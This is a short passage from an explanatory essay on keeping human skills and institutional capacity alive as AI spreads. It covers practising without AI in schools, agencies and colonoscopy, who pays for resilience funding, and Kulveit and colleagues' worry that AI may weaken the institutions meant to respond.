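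A school could hold some lessons and exams without AI. A benefits agency could keep a team that decides some claims without it. A hospital could ask its doctors to practise by doing some colonoscopies without the AI tool, but this might harm patients. If the later detection rates in the Polish study applied to similar patients, doctors would find adenomas in about 29 fewer patients for every 1,000 examinations done without the tool. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid that risk.

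The public will often pay for these measures, rather than the companies that profit from AI. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is about 44 times the fund for a programme that a court in New Mexico set out and ordered Meta to finance, but the OpenAI Foundation's commitment is voluntary.

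If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the deeper problem is that AI may weaken the institutions that are supposed to respond. It would be time to worry if tests showed that people's skills were falling and the budgets for maintaining them were falling too. By then, voters might still be able to demand a change, but they would have less bargaining power.
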